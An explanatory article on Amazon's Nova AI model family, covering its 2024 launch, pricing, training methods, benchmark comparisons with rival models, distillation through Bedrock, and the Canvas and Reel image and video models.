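# Amazon's Nova AI models, from their 2024 launch to the 2026 retirements

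## What is Amazon Nova, and why did Amazon build its own models?

Amazon Nova is a family of AI models that Amazon developed itself and began selling through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2024. The first models produced text, images and short videos, and later ones could hold a spoken conversation. Amazon launched a second generation in December 2025. During 2026 it retired or stopped developing most of the high-end and creative models, kept some cheaper ones, and moved its resources to a new team. That team's first model, Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 without the Nova name.

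Nova corresponds to GPT, the model that generates replies in OpenAI's ChatGPT application. Amazon runs a website, nova.amazon.com, where people can try the Nova models, but it sells them mainly to companies that build them into their own software. Someone may therefore use Nova inside an advertising tool or a customer service line without ever seeing its name.

### How a company buys a model's output

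Every Nova model is a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains on broad data and that customers can use for many tasks. Older machine learning systems mostly did one job each, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. In April 2023, AWS attributed the difference to the size of the new models and the breadth of their training data. The largest pre-trained model of 2019 had 330 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while the largest in 2023 had more than 500 billion. Customers can also fine-tune a foundation model for their own work by training a private copy further on labelled examples. AWS said as few as 20 could be enough.

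Text models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words. Four tokens make roughly three English words. Providers also charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. Nova 2 Sonic, a voice model from December 2025, cost $3 per million input speech tokens and $12 per million output speech tokens, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At those rates, 10,000 speech tokens of input and 10,000 of output cost a total of 15 cents.

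A model's context window is the most input, measured in tokens, that it can consider at once. The smallest of the first Nova models had a window of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words. Two others had windows of 300,000 tokens, which Amazon equated with 30 minutes of video. Customers with more material than fits in the window have to split or summarise it first.

Customers use Nova through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that also offers other companies' models. AWS's *Amazon*, the documentation page for Amazon's own models, describes a short procedure. A developer opens an AWS account, generates a key (in effect a password for programs) and writes a few lines of code that send Bedrock the name of a model, a prompt and, optionally, a cap on the length of the reply. Bedrock runs the model on Amazon's machines and returns the answer. On the standard tier, the customer pays per token with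 no commitment. Another tier charges less for work that can wait.

Models from Anthropic, Meta and other companies are available through the same interface as Nova. A developer can often switch from Claude, Anthropic's model, to Nova by changing little more than the model's name in the request. This made Nova easy to try and about as easy to stop using.

### Titan, Olympus and the AGI organisation

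AWS announced Bedrock, which predates Nova, on 13 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The announcement included models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic and Stability AI, and two of Amazon's own, called Titan. One Titan model generated text such as summaries and blog posts. The other was an embeddings model, which turned a text into a list of numbers so that a program could find texts with similar meanings by comparing their numbers. Amazon's product search already used something similar.

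Titan seems to have attracted little attention. On the day Nova launched, *Amazon unveils its Nova collection of AI models to compete with ChatGPT* (AFP, 2024) described Amazon's AI offerings until then as largely access to other companies' models.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, began a larger effort in the summer of 2023. *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023) quoted a leaked email in which Jassy told staff that the company had built several language models in different places and would now "pool some resources centrally to build our most ambitious LLMs" (large language models). Rohit Prasad, until then the head of the Alexa voice assistant, would lead the work and report directly to Jassy. According to GeekWire, Prasad, who had joined Amazon in 2013, became head scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a hypothetical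 AI as versatile as a person. His group, called the AGI organisation after his title, built Nova. He ran it until he left Amazon at the end of 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*.

The public first heard of the group's work through unconfirmed reports. In November 2023, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amazon was training a model codenamed Olympus with 2 trillion parameters, about twice the figure then reported for OpenAI's GPT-4. They said AWS's corporate clients wanted top-performing models and that homegrown ones would make AWS more attractive, according to Hu (2023) in *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'*. The Information had reported that Olympus might also power features in Amazon's online store and in Alexa, according to Tech.co's *How Will Amazon’s New AI Model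 ‘Olympus’ Compare to ChatGPT?* Amazon declined to comment to Reuters. Amazon's announcement of the Nova launch a year later gave no parameter counts, so it remains unclear whether any Nova model descends from Olympus.

Amazon was meanwhile investing in Anthropic, whose Claude models Bedrock had carried from the start. It announced a $4 billion investment in September 2023. *Amazon to invest an additional $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (Associated Press, 2024) reported the second instalment on 22 November 2024, which brought the total to $8 billion and left Amazon a minority investor. In return, Anthropic made AWS its primary cloud and training partner and planned to train its most advanced models on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Anthropic also said that tens of thousands of companies were by then using Claude through Bedrock. Amazon launched Nova, which competes with Claude, eleven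 days after the second instalment was reported.

### The launch of 3 December 2024

Jassy introduced Nova on stage at re:Invent, the yearly AWS conference in Las Vegas. Amazon (2024) announced six models, four of which produced text:

- Nova Micro accepted only text. Amazon built it for speed and quoted a rate of 210 tokens a second.
- Nova Lite was a low-cost multimodal model, one that handles more than one kind of data. It accepted images and video as well as text.
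- Nova Pro accepted the same inputs as Lite and was the more capable of the two.
- Nova Premier was to be the strongest. Amazon meant it for complex reasoning and for distillation, in which a developer trains a small, cheap model on the outputs of a larger one.

The remaining two were creative models. Nova Canvas generated and edited images, and Nova Reel generated videos six seconds long.

Customers could use five of the six models that day, all from data centres in the United States, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). The sixth, Premier, the family's top model, was still in training, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Amazon introduces Nova family of multimodal AI foundation models* (2024).

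Amazon gave dates for much of what was missing. It planned to release Premier and a speech-to-speech model in the first quarter of 2025, support context windows of more than 2 million tokens early that year, and generate two-minute videos within months. It also promised to release an "any-to-any" model in the middle of 2025 that would take in text, images, audio and video and produce any of them.

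Amazon released the models later than planned. Premier and the speech model, Nova Sonic, came out in April 2025. Nova 2 Omni, the closest model to the planned any-to-any one, became available to selected customers in December 2025. Nova 2 Lite, released the same month, had a large context window of 1 million tokens, but this was less than half of what Amazon had announced a year earlier.

### Why build what a partner already sells?

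Goldman (2024) noted in *Amazon’s new Nova models are part of its master plan* that many people who follow Amazon wondered why it had built its own models. Jassy gave several reasons in his keynote, and the one that drew the most attention was choice. He had expected Amazon's own developers to settle on one model. Many did use Claude, but others used Meta's Llama, models from the French company Mistral, or Amazon's own models, and Jassy concluded that there would never be "one tool to rule the world".

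Customers' desire for variety is a better reason for Amazon to sell many models than to build its own. Bedrock already offered a selection, and the day after the Nova launch AWS opened Bedrock Marketplace with 100 models. If customers only wanted variety, Amazon could have kept offering other companies' models.

Price explains more of Amazon's decision to build its own models. Jassy told the audience that the cost of computing "really matters" once a company uses generative AI on a large scale. When AWS announced Bedrock in 2023, it had argued that most of the spending would eventually go on running models, because a developer trains a model only periodically but a popular application calls it constantly. A company that makes millions of calls an hour may well accept a slightly worse model at a quarter of the price. Amazon advertised Micro, Lite and Pro as at least 75% cheaper than the best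 models in their respective classes on Bedrock.

Some press coverage dropped the last two words, which limit the comparison to models sold on Bedrock. In December 2024, Bedrock sold neither OpenAI's GPT models nor Google's Gemini, two of Nova's main rivals. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who tried Nova right away, found its price and performance competitive with Gemini, which made it very inexpensive. *Amazon’s new AI cloud strategy is ripped straight from the e-commerce playbook* (Del Rey, 2024) quoted his view that Amazon "may have earned a spot among the top tier of model providers". His favorable verdict followed a quick test, and it implies that Nova was cheap next to Claude but had no comparable advantage over Google.

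Amazon also promoted Nova's speed, again comparing it only with other models on Bedrock. Amazon said Micro, Lite and Pro were the fastest there in their classes. Jassy argued more broadly that a capable model is not enough if users have to wait for it.

Amazon also needed models for its own products. Prasad said that about 1,000 generative AI applications were in progress inside the company, and told Goldman that some of the needs were "urgent". The Prime Video team wanted to recap seasons of television, which takes a model that can process video. Amazon's advertising business wanted to generate video, and Prasad said that Anthropic, as far as he knew, had no model that could. This seems a sufficient answer to critics who called Canvas and Reel me-too products, since Amazon's investment in Anthropic could not give the advertising team what it wanted. It explains much less about why Amazon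 built Micro, Lite and Pro, because Claude could already do their text work.

Goldman said, more bluntly than Amazon's executives did, that the company also did not want to depend on Anthropic or any other outside supplier, and that it would find it harder to push prices down if it sold only Anthropic's models. As a minority investor in Anthropic, Amazon does not set Claude's price, and the rest of the evidence also fits this explanation.

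Del Rey compared the arrangement to Amazon's store, where outside merchants supply about 60% of the goods sold and Amazon adds products under its own brands to fill gaps in category or price. In this comparison, Nova was the store brand, sold alongside Claude and Llama. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester made a similar point two years later, when Amazon released Ergo. He told Herrera (2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*) that Amazon often makes in-house versions of services it offers, and that the new model "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone".

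Like a store brand, Nova only had to be good enough, but in 2024 there were doubts about whether it was. Six months before the launch, more than a dozen former employees who had worked on AI for Alexa told Fortune (2024) that the organisation was far behind Google, Microsoft and Meta. They said Amazon still could not ship the new Alexa it had demonstrated in September 2023. Goldman reported a more general objection, that developers building reliable applications care about performance before cost, and wondered whether Nova would persuade them to switch.

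Amazon's own test results gave the objection some support. Nova Pro, the best Nova model on sale that day, matched or beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 9 of 20 benchmarks, even though Amazon counted overlapping margins of error as a match. A customer who wanted the strongest model on Bedrock had little reason to leave Claude. Nova's low price also did not support Amazon's claim of "frontier intelligence", which meant that Nova was among the most capable models in existence.

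### The family from December 2024 to December 2026

Bedrock retires a model in two stages. It first marks the model as Legacy, which means that active users can still run it but it has a closing date. The model then closes at end of life. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* records the closures of Canvas, Reel and the first Sonic, and an earlier AWS schedule gives the date for Premier. The best guide to the models still on offer is the line-up that Amazon updated on 22 October 2026. Omni never had a formal closing date, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*, although Amazon had reportedly cut back its development by July 2026. Amazon also used the Nova name for two services, Nova Forge for building customised models and Nova Act for agents that operate a web browser. Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released as an open-weight model (one that anyone can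 download, run and modify), is part of this history but is not a Nova model.

| Model | Purpose | First release | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | Fast text model | 3 December 2024 | In the October 2026 line-up |
| Nova Lite | Low-cost multimodal model | 3 December 2024 | Nova 2 Lite had replaced it in the line-up |
| Nova Pro | More capable multimodal model | 3 December 2024 | In the October 2026 line-up |
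| Nova Canvas | Image generation | 3 December 2024 | End of life 30 September 2026 |
| Nova Reel | Video generation | 3 December 2024 | End of life 30 September 2026 |
| Nova Sonic | Spoken conversation | April 2025 | End of life 14 September 2026 |
| Nova Premier | Complex reasoning; teacher for distillation | April 2025 | Scheduled end of life 14 September 2026 |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | Search across text, images, video and audio | October 2025 | In the October 2026 line-up |
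| Nova 2 Lite | Low-cost reasoning model | 2 December 2025 | In the October 2026 line-up |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Spoken conversation | 2 December 2025 | Nova 2.5 Sonic had succeeded it |
| Nova 2 Pro | More capable reasoning model | December 2025, preview | Absent from the October 2026 line-up |
| Nova 2 Omni | Multimodal input and output | December 2025, preview | Development cut back; absent from the line-up |
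| Nova 2.5 Sonic | Spoken conversation | 2026, by 22 October | In the October 2026 line-up |
| Ergo (not a Nova model) | Software engineering and agents | 1 December 2026 | Newly released, open-weight |

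## How did the first text models and Nova Premier work?

Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier each took in a prompt and wrote text in reply. They differed in what the prompt could contain, how long it could be, and the speed and quality of the answers. Most of the technical information about them comes from two reports by Amazon. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025), first issued in December 2024 when Micro, Lite and Pro went on sale, describes those three models. A much shorter addendum on Premier, dated 30 April 2025 (Amazon, 2025), gives test results but almost no information about how Amazon built the model.

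### Inputs, outputs and context windows

Lite, Pro and Premier accepted text, images and video, but not sound, so their answers about a recorded meeting would have been based only on the video's images.

Premier's context window held 1 million tokens, compared with 300,000 for Lite and Pro and 128,000 for Micro. Amazon said Premier's window could fit a document of more than 400 pages or a 90-minute video, compared with 30 minutes of video for Lite and Pro. According to its documentation, AWS limited replies to 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, for Micro and Lite, and 25,000 tokens for Premier. Premier could therefore take in a large program in a single request, but a developer who wanted the whole program rewritten might have to ask for it in pieces.

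A model may accept a long input and still overlook most of it. Amazon tested its first three models for this by hiding one piece of information in a long text and asking for it, a standard test known as needle in a haystack. The texts ranged from 32,000 tokens to each model's limit, and Amazon reported that the models found the information wherever it was placed.

Finding one planted sentence is easier than following a long work as a whole. On LVBench, a set of 1,549 questions about 99 YouTube videos, Pro answered 41.6% correctly, compared with 33.1% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 30.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Amazon published no results for Premier on LVBench or the planted-sentence test, although the million-token window was one of Premier's main selling points.

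### Architecture and training

Micro, Lite and Pro use the Transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. The software first splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, the network calculates how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes in their numbers, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. So "bank" ends up with different numbers near "river" than near "loan". After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a long answer takes longer and costs more than a short one.

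Amazon described the order of training but did not explain how Lite and Pro convert images and video frames into a form the Transformer can use.

The first stage was pretraining, in which developers typically adjust a language model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of data. Amazon used text in over 200 languages, with particular emphasis on 15, along with images and other media. It said the data included licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available material, but did not say how much of each it used.

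After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. If someone types a question, it may add more questions instead of answering it. Amazon therefore used supervised fine-tuning next, training the models further on instructions paired with good responses. Some of the pairs included images or video.

Amazon then used human preferences, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one. It used such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual method, training fits the scores so that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%.

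Amazon named two methods for the last stage. Direct Preference Optimization works directly from the pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the model before this stage. With Proximal Policy Optimization, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. It makes small adjustments because a large one could ruin what earlier training achieved. Amazon did not say which Nova models it trained with which method.

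The first report gives more detail about hardware. Amazon trained the models on its own Trainium1 chips and on two generations of Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, and ran parallel trainings to make sure the results were equally good. Machines often fail during large training runs, and Amazon cut the average time to restart on its Trainium clusters to 6.5 minutes, against a target of nine. Training normally stores many intermediate results, but developers can save memory by discarding some and recalculating them later. Amazon said its version of this technique used about half as much memory as Nvidia's, for about 2% more calculation. Amazon did not say how much of the work ran on Trainium, so readers cannot tell from the report how much of Nova it could have built without Nvidia's chips.

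Amazon also didn't disclose parameter counts, the number of training tokens or the total computing power used. It disclosed even less about Premier. It mentioned the model's pretraining and later training but described neither, and it did not name the architecture. Premier probably resembled Pro, since Amazon presented the second report as an addendum to the first.

AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* gives one hint about the models' relative sizes. It tells customers to choose a teacher model "significantly larger" than the student, and lists Premier as a teacher for Pro, and Pro as a teacher for Lite and Micro. Premier was therefore presumably the largest of the four, followed by Pro.

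### Amazon's test results for Pro

Amazon compared the models with their rivals on public benchmarks. Six of these cover the main skills:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
- GPQA consists of difficult science questions by people who have or are pursuing PhDs. Amazon tested Premier on a harder selection called Diamond.
- MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions. For Premier, Amazon used a selection of 500.
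- MMMU poses college-level questions that involve images.
- The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) measures whether a model picks the right software function for a request and fills in the right values.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software for the model to repair. Amazon reported it only for Premier.

In December 2024, Amazon published these scores for Pro and four rivals, in percent:

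| Test | Nova Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.9 | 89.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 86.0 |
| GPQA | 46.9 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 48.4 | 46.7 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 78.3 | 86.5 | 76.6 | 68.0 |
| MMMU | 61.7 | 70.4 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 60.3 |
| BFCL | 68.4 | 61.3 | 59.8 | 68.9 | 54.3 |

Pro did not come first on any of the five. It tied with GPT-4o in mathematics and nearly tied with it in function calling, where it beat Claude by seven points. However, Amazon took Claude's function-calling (BFCL) score from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its other scores from the stronger October version. Pro was well behind Claude on questions about science and images.

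Pro did better with video and web pages. In a test of describing short videos, it scored 77.8 to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 64.6. On GroundUI-1K, a model sees a screenshot of a website and has to give the position of the right button. Pro was correct 81.4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.3% and GPT-4o 13.4%. Gaps that large probably have more to do with whether a developer had trained its model to give screen positions than with general ability. Anthropic had nearly closed the gap four months later. On a similar test called ScreenSpot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right text element 90.0% of the time and Premier 91.7%.

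### Amazon's test results for Premier

Amazon compared Premier with two newer rivals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It also kept the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the comparison.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | GPT-4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.9 | 87.4 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 88.3 |
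| GPQA Diamond | 50.0 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 82.2 | 78.0 |
| MMMU | 62.0 | 68.0 | 74.4 | 71.8 | 70.4 |
| BFCL | 60.8 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | not given | 42.4 | 38.0 | 62.3 | 49.0 |

Premier scored higher than Pro on all five tests for which both have scores. In Amazon's full table of 17 tests, Pro scored higher only on IFEval, by 0.6 points. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as using a given keyword three times.

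The rival models GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each beat Premier on five of the six tests above. The largest gap was in software engineering, where Premier fixed about 212 of the 500 faults and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 312. Premier had the highest score in the full table on four tests, all visual: reading documents, answering questions about videos, counting objects in images and finding text elements on a screen.

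AWS's launch post, *Amazon Nova Premier*, called the model comparable to "the best non-reasoning models in the industry" and equal or better on about half of the tests. The claim about half the tests roughly fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Premier beat on six of the 14 tests they shared, with a split result on a seventh. It does not fit the newer rivals, since Premier outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five of 16 tests and GPT-4.5 on six of 17. AWS could reach half only by also counting results that were statistically too close to call.

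### How much weight the scores can bear

For tests that simply mark each answer right or wrong, Amazon calculated a margin of error from the score *S* (as a fraction) and the number of questions *N*:

margin = 1.96 × √(S × (1 − S) / N)

The first report includes HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. Pro solved 89.0%, with a margin of error of 4.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 93.7%, with a margin of 3.7 points. The two ranges overlap, and Amazon treated such results as a match. However, the overlap only means that 164 problems are too few to separate the models clearly, and Claude may well have been better.

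The formula also accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test, not for differences in how developers run it. Amazon used its rivals' published scores where it could find them and ran the tests itself otherwise. On MMLU, Google had given Gemini five worked examples before each question, while Amazon gave Nova none but asked it to reason step by step. Amazon also listed the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.3% on MMLU in its first report and at 88.3% in its second. BFCL changes over time as well, and Pro's score on it fell from 68.4% to 60.8% between the reports. Differences of a point or two in these tables are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

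Scores on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, edit code and run programs. Amazon tested Premier with a simple scaffold of its own, but quoted scores that rival developers had obtained with other scaffolds. This difference may explain some of the 20-point gap between Premier and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but probably not all of it.

Amazon's choice of rivals matters more than any of these details. It compared its models with Google's Gemini models in December 2024 but with no Google model in April 2025. It also left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and are especially strong in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had described its first reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, in September 2024. Amazon cited OpenAI's o1 document as a source for GPT-4o's scores but gave no scores for o1. In April 2025 it used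 Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its thinking mode, the model's main new feature.

AWS was open about this and wrote "non-reasoning" in the launch post. That category is fair for a customer who needs quick answers, but Amazon had presented Premier as its model for complex tasks. A customer with a complex task would want to know how it compared with the strongest models available, including reasoning models. Amazon's own figures seem to justify Neowin's headline, *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model*. A full comparison also needs independent test results and Nova's prices, both covered later.

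### Premier as a teacher

Premier was also slower than Pro. It produced 63 tokens a second and Pro produced 150, according to measurements that Amazon took from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Premier was still faster than GPT-4.5, at 54, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 42. An application that handles millions of simple requests needs a faster, cheaper model. For this, Amazon offered distillation for one particular task, with Premier as the teacher and a smaller Nova model as the student.

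AWS made distillation on Bedrock generally available on 1 May 2025, the day after Premier's launch. AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock* describes the procedure:

1. The customer chooses a teacher and a student from a list of permitted pairs. Premier could teach Pro, Lite or Micro. AWS's list only pairs models from the same company, so a customer could not use one of Meta's Llama models to teach Nova.
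2. The customer uploads prompts that are typical of the task, and can add a few model answers for the teacher to imitate. If an application already uses the teacher, Bedrock can take the prompts and answers from its logs instead.
3. Bedrock sends the prompts to the teacher and collects the answers. It may also write similar prompts to get more variety, up to a total of 15,000 pairs, and charges the teacher's normal rate for the extra calls.
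4. Bedrock sets some pairs aside for checking and fine-tunes the student on the rest. This adjusts the student's parameters so that answers like the teacher's become more probable.
5. The customer receives a private version of the student, tests it and puts it to use.

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning in which a large model (the teacher), rather than people, writes the answers used to train a smaller one (the student). The customer doesn't have to collect thousands of good examples by hand, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes and is prepared only for the kind of prompt in the training data. Using Premier's answers to train Micro to sort customer complaints, for example, does not make Micro as good as Premier at mathematics.

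### An example: sorting video searches

In April 2026, AWS's *Optimize video semantic search intent with Amazon Nova Model Distillation* presented a complete example. The application can search a video collection by pictures, sound, speech transcripts, or metadata such as titles and dates. Before each search, a language model reads the query and gives these four sources weights that add up to 1. For "Olivia talking about growing up in poverty", the transcript gets 0.6, the pictures 0.2, and the sound and metadata 0.1 each.

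AWS had first used Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model for this step. It worked well, but a search took two to four seconds, and the step accounted for about three quarters of that time. So AWS tried to train Micro for the job, using Premier as the teacher model.

The engineers used Premier to generate 10,000 example queries with suitable weights. They then uploaded the examples and started a job to train Micro on them, which Bedrock should complete within a few hours. Before this training, Micro often wrapped its answer in explanations or returned incomplete data that the search program could not read. For the query "sunset over mountains", it gave the sound a weight of 0.3. The distilled version gave the pictures 0.8, the metadata 0.2 and the sound 0, in the correct format.

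AWS then compared the distilled Micro with Claude 4.5 Haiku on 100 new queries. A larger Claude model graded the answers on a five-point scale, where 4 meant that the weights were within 0.10 of the reference and the explanation was clear. Both models scored 4.0. Micro took 833 milliseconds on average, and Haiku took 1,741. AWS reported a saving of over 95% in running costs.

The gains in speed and cost are credible because a distilled Micro runs at Micro's speed and price. The evidence on quality is weaker because Premier also wrote the reference answers for the 100 test queries, so the grades mostly measured how closely each model agreed with Premier. Micro had been trained on 10,000 of Premier's examples, while Haiku had not been trained on any. AWS did not report whether users found the right videos more often, or how Premier itself would have scored. Still, the example convincingly shows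 that distillation can teach a small model a narrow task it could not do before.

### Amazon's other figures for distillation

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025) advertised distilled models that were up to 500% faster and 75% cheaper than the originals, with less than 2% loss of accuracy for uses such as answering questions from retrieved documents. The speed figure is a best case, and all three figures are for the whole service, which then also covered models from Meta and Anthropic.

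The figure specific to Nova came from Premier's launch post, where AWS said it had distilled Premier into Pro for choosing and calling software functions. AWS said the new Pro was 20% more accurate than the ordinary one and consistently matched Premier, but it did not publish the underlying scores. On BFCL, which tests the same general skill, Premier led Pro by only 2.9 points, so Pro would have gained little by matching it. Since a 20% improvement only brought Pro level with Premier, AWS must have used a task on which Pro had started much further behind. The claim may be correct for that task, but customers could not expect the same improvement everywhere.

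AWS's detailed scores before and after distillation come from Llama models. *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation* describes how AWS used a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to train one with 3 billion to call functions in the field of entertainment, with only about 200 training examples. On requests with a single available function, the smaller model's score rose from 0.478 to 0.783, and to 0.826 when Bedrock generated additional examples. The experiment is good evidence for the method but not direct evidence about Premier, and AWS tested only one field with about 200 questions.

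AWS also proposed using Premier to coordinate other models. In its launch post's example, Premier split a question about renewable energy investments among several agents running on Pro, then combined their findings into a report. Once this worked, the customer could distil Premier's part into Micro and stop paying for Premier. Using Premier only during development suited its position as a model that was better than Pro but behind its rivals.

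### When did Premier come out?

Premier became generally available on 30 April 2025, and customers could use it that day from three AWS regions in the United States. Amazon's report and AWS's public notice, *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025), have the same date.

AWS's *Nova Premier*, a later page in the Bedrock documentation, gives the launch date as 31 October 2025. This must be wrong, because AWS was already offering Premier as a teacher on 1 May. The date also conflicts with AWS's promise to keep every model on Bedrock for at least 12 months before its end of life, since the same page puts Premier's end of life at 14 September 2026, less than 11 months after the supposed launch. The page also rules out an end of life before 31 October 2026, which contradicts the September date.

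AWS's documentation also gives slightly wrong dates for other Nova models. It lists Micro and Lite as launching on 5 December 2024, two days after their actual launch, and the speech model Sonic as launching in March 2025. It is unclear where the October date for Premier came from. The same page gives October 2024 as the knowledge cutoff for Premier, Micro and Lite, so Premier was newer than the other two but had no more recent knowledge.

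### The first Nova Sonic

Nova Sonic, the speech model, came out on 8 April 2025, three weeks before Premier. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts new Amazon Nova Sonic voice model* (2025) explained that voice applications usually use one model to transcribe what the user says, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. The transcript loses the speaker's tone, and each step adds delay. Sonic combined speech understanding and generation in a single model, so it could adapt its voice to how the user sounded as well as to the words. It returned both speech and a transcript. At launch it spoke only English, with American and British voices. Neowin's *Amazon announces Nova Sonic audio model, claiming to outperform OpenAI and Google* listed a context window of 300,000 tokens and a limit of eight minutes per connection. Amazon added Spanish in June 2025. It also used parts of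 the model in Alexa+, the new version of its voice assistant.

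## How did Canvas and Reel make images and video?

Nova Canvas generated images from written descriptions, and Nova Reel generated silent videos from them. Amazon sold both from December 2024 until it retired them on 30 September 2026. Both were diffusion models, which start with random noise across the whole picture and remove it in steps until an image remains. Amazon's text models instead build an answer one token at a time.

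### From noise to a picture

Developers train a diffusion model by spoiling pictures. The training program takes a captioned picture *x*, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

noisy picture = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The picture is almost intact when *a* is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when *a* is close to 0. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates *ε*. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise. The caption helps because a pale smudge could be a sheep or a cloud, and the words make one of them more likely.

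To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the network makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner result. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt.

Developers commonly add a step that ties the picture more closely to the prompt. The network makes one estimate with the prompt (*e*₁) and one without it (*e*₀), and the software exaggerates the difference:

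estimate used = e₀ + s × (e₁ − e₀)

A larger *s* makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Canvas probably worked this way, because customers could set its "CFG scale", and CFG usually stands for classifier-free guidance, the name of this technique. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), a service card describing the model's uses and limits, says lower values gave more random and creative results.

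### Amazon's design

Six seconds of Reel's video contained 144 frames of 1280 × 720 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes about 400 million numbers, and it would be very expensive to run a large network over all of them at every step. Amazon therefore used latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the picture:

1. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and converts them into numbers that guide the diffusion model.
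2. The software fills a compressed representation, called a latent, with random numbers.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise from the latent in repeated steps.
4. A decoder expands the clean latent into an image or video frames.

The decoder is half of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and restore them. Amazon pretrained Canvas and Reel on data from the same kinds of sources as the text models, then fine-tuned them. It did not disclose their size, the number of steps or the amount of data. For latent diffusion, Amazon cites a paper by William Peebles and Saining Xie on diffusion with Transformers, so the network that removed the noise was probably a Transformer.

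Amazon's technical report hardly mentions how Reel handled time. *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025), AWS's service card for the model, adds that Reel first produced several compressed key frames and then expanded them into a full video. This presumably helped an object look the same at the end of a clip as at the start. The investment firm Activant Capital explains that most leading video models compress height, width and time together, and that a weak compressor causes blur, jerky motion or flicker. Amazon did not say whether Reel compressed several frames together or each one separately.

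Both models learned from captioned pictures or videos, not from 3D models or the physics of light. AWS warned that they could get fingers and noses wrong or produce impossible angles and inconsistent lighting. It also told customers not to expect coherent text in the picture, although a short phrase on a sign could work.

### Making and editing images with Canvas

Canvas took English prompts of up to 1,024 characters. It produced images from 512 × 512 to about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, in any shape between 1:4 and 4:1, up to a total of 4.2 million pixels. Most of its other features let customers control or change a picture:

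- Inpainting replaced or removed something inside an image. The customer marked the area with a mask image or described it in words, such as "the sofa".
- Outpainting replaced the background or extended the picture beyond its edges.
- Image conditioning kept the layout of a reference picture while the prompt changed its content.
- Colour guidance took a list of colour codes, so a company could ask for its exact brand colours.
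- Image variation produced new pictures similar to one or more that the customer supplied.
- Background removal cut out the subject.

In April 2025 AWS added fine-tuning, so a company could adapt Canvas to its own style. AWS News Feed (2025), a site that summarises AWS announcements, listed architecture, fashion, manufacturing and advertising as possible uses. Another summary on the site gave AWS's examples of interior design and product photography, where companies could compare ideas without arranging a photo shoot for each (AWS News Feed, 2025). These were AWS's suggestions and don't show how many customers used Canvas this way.

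### Virtual try-on

On 2 July 2025, AWS added virtual try-on to Nova Canvas. The feature could put a garment on a photographed shopper or a piece of furniture in a photographed room, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas adds virtual try-on and style options for image generation* (2025). AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas update* also announced eight preset artistic styles.

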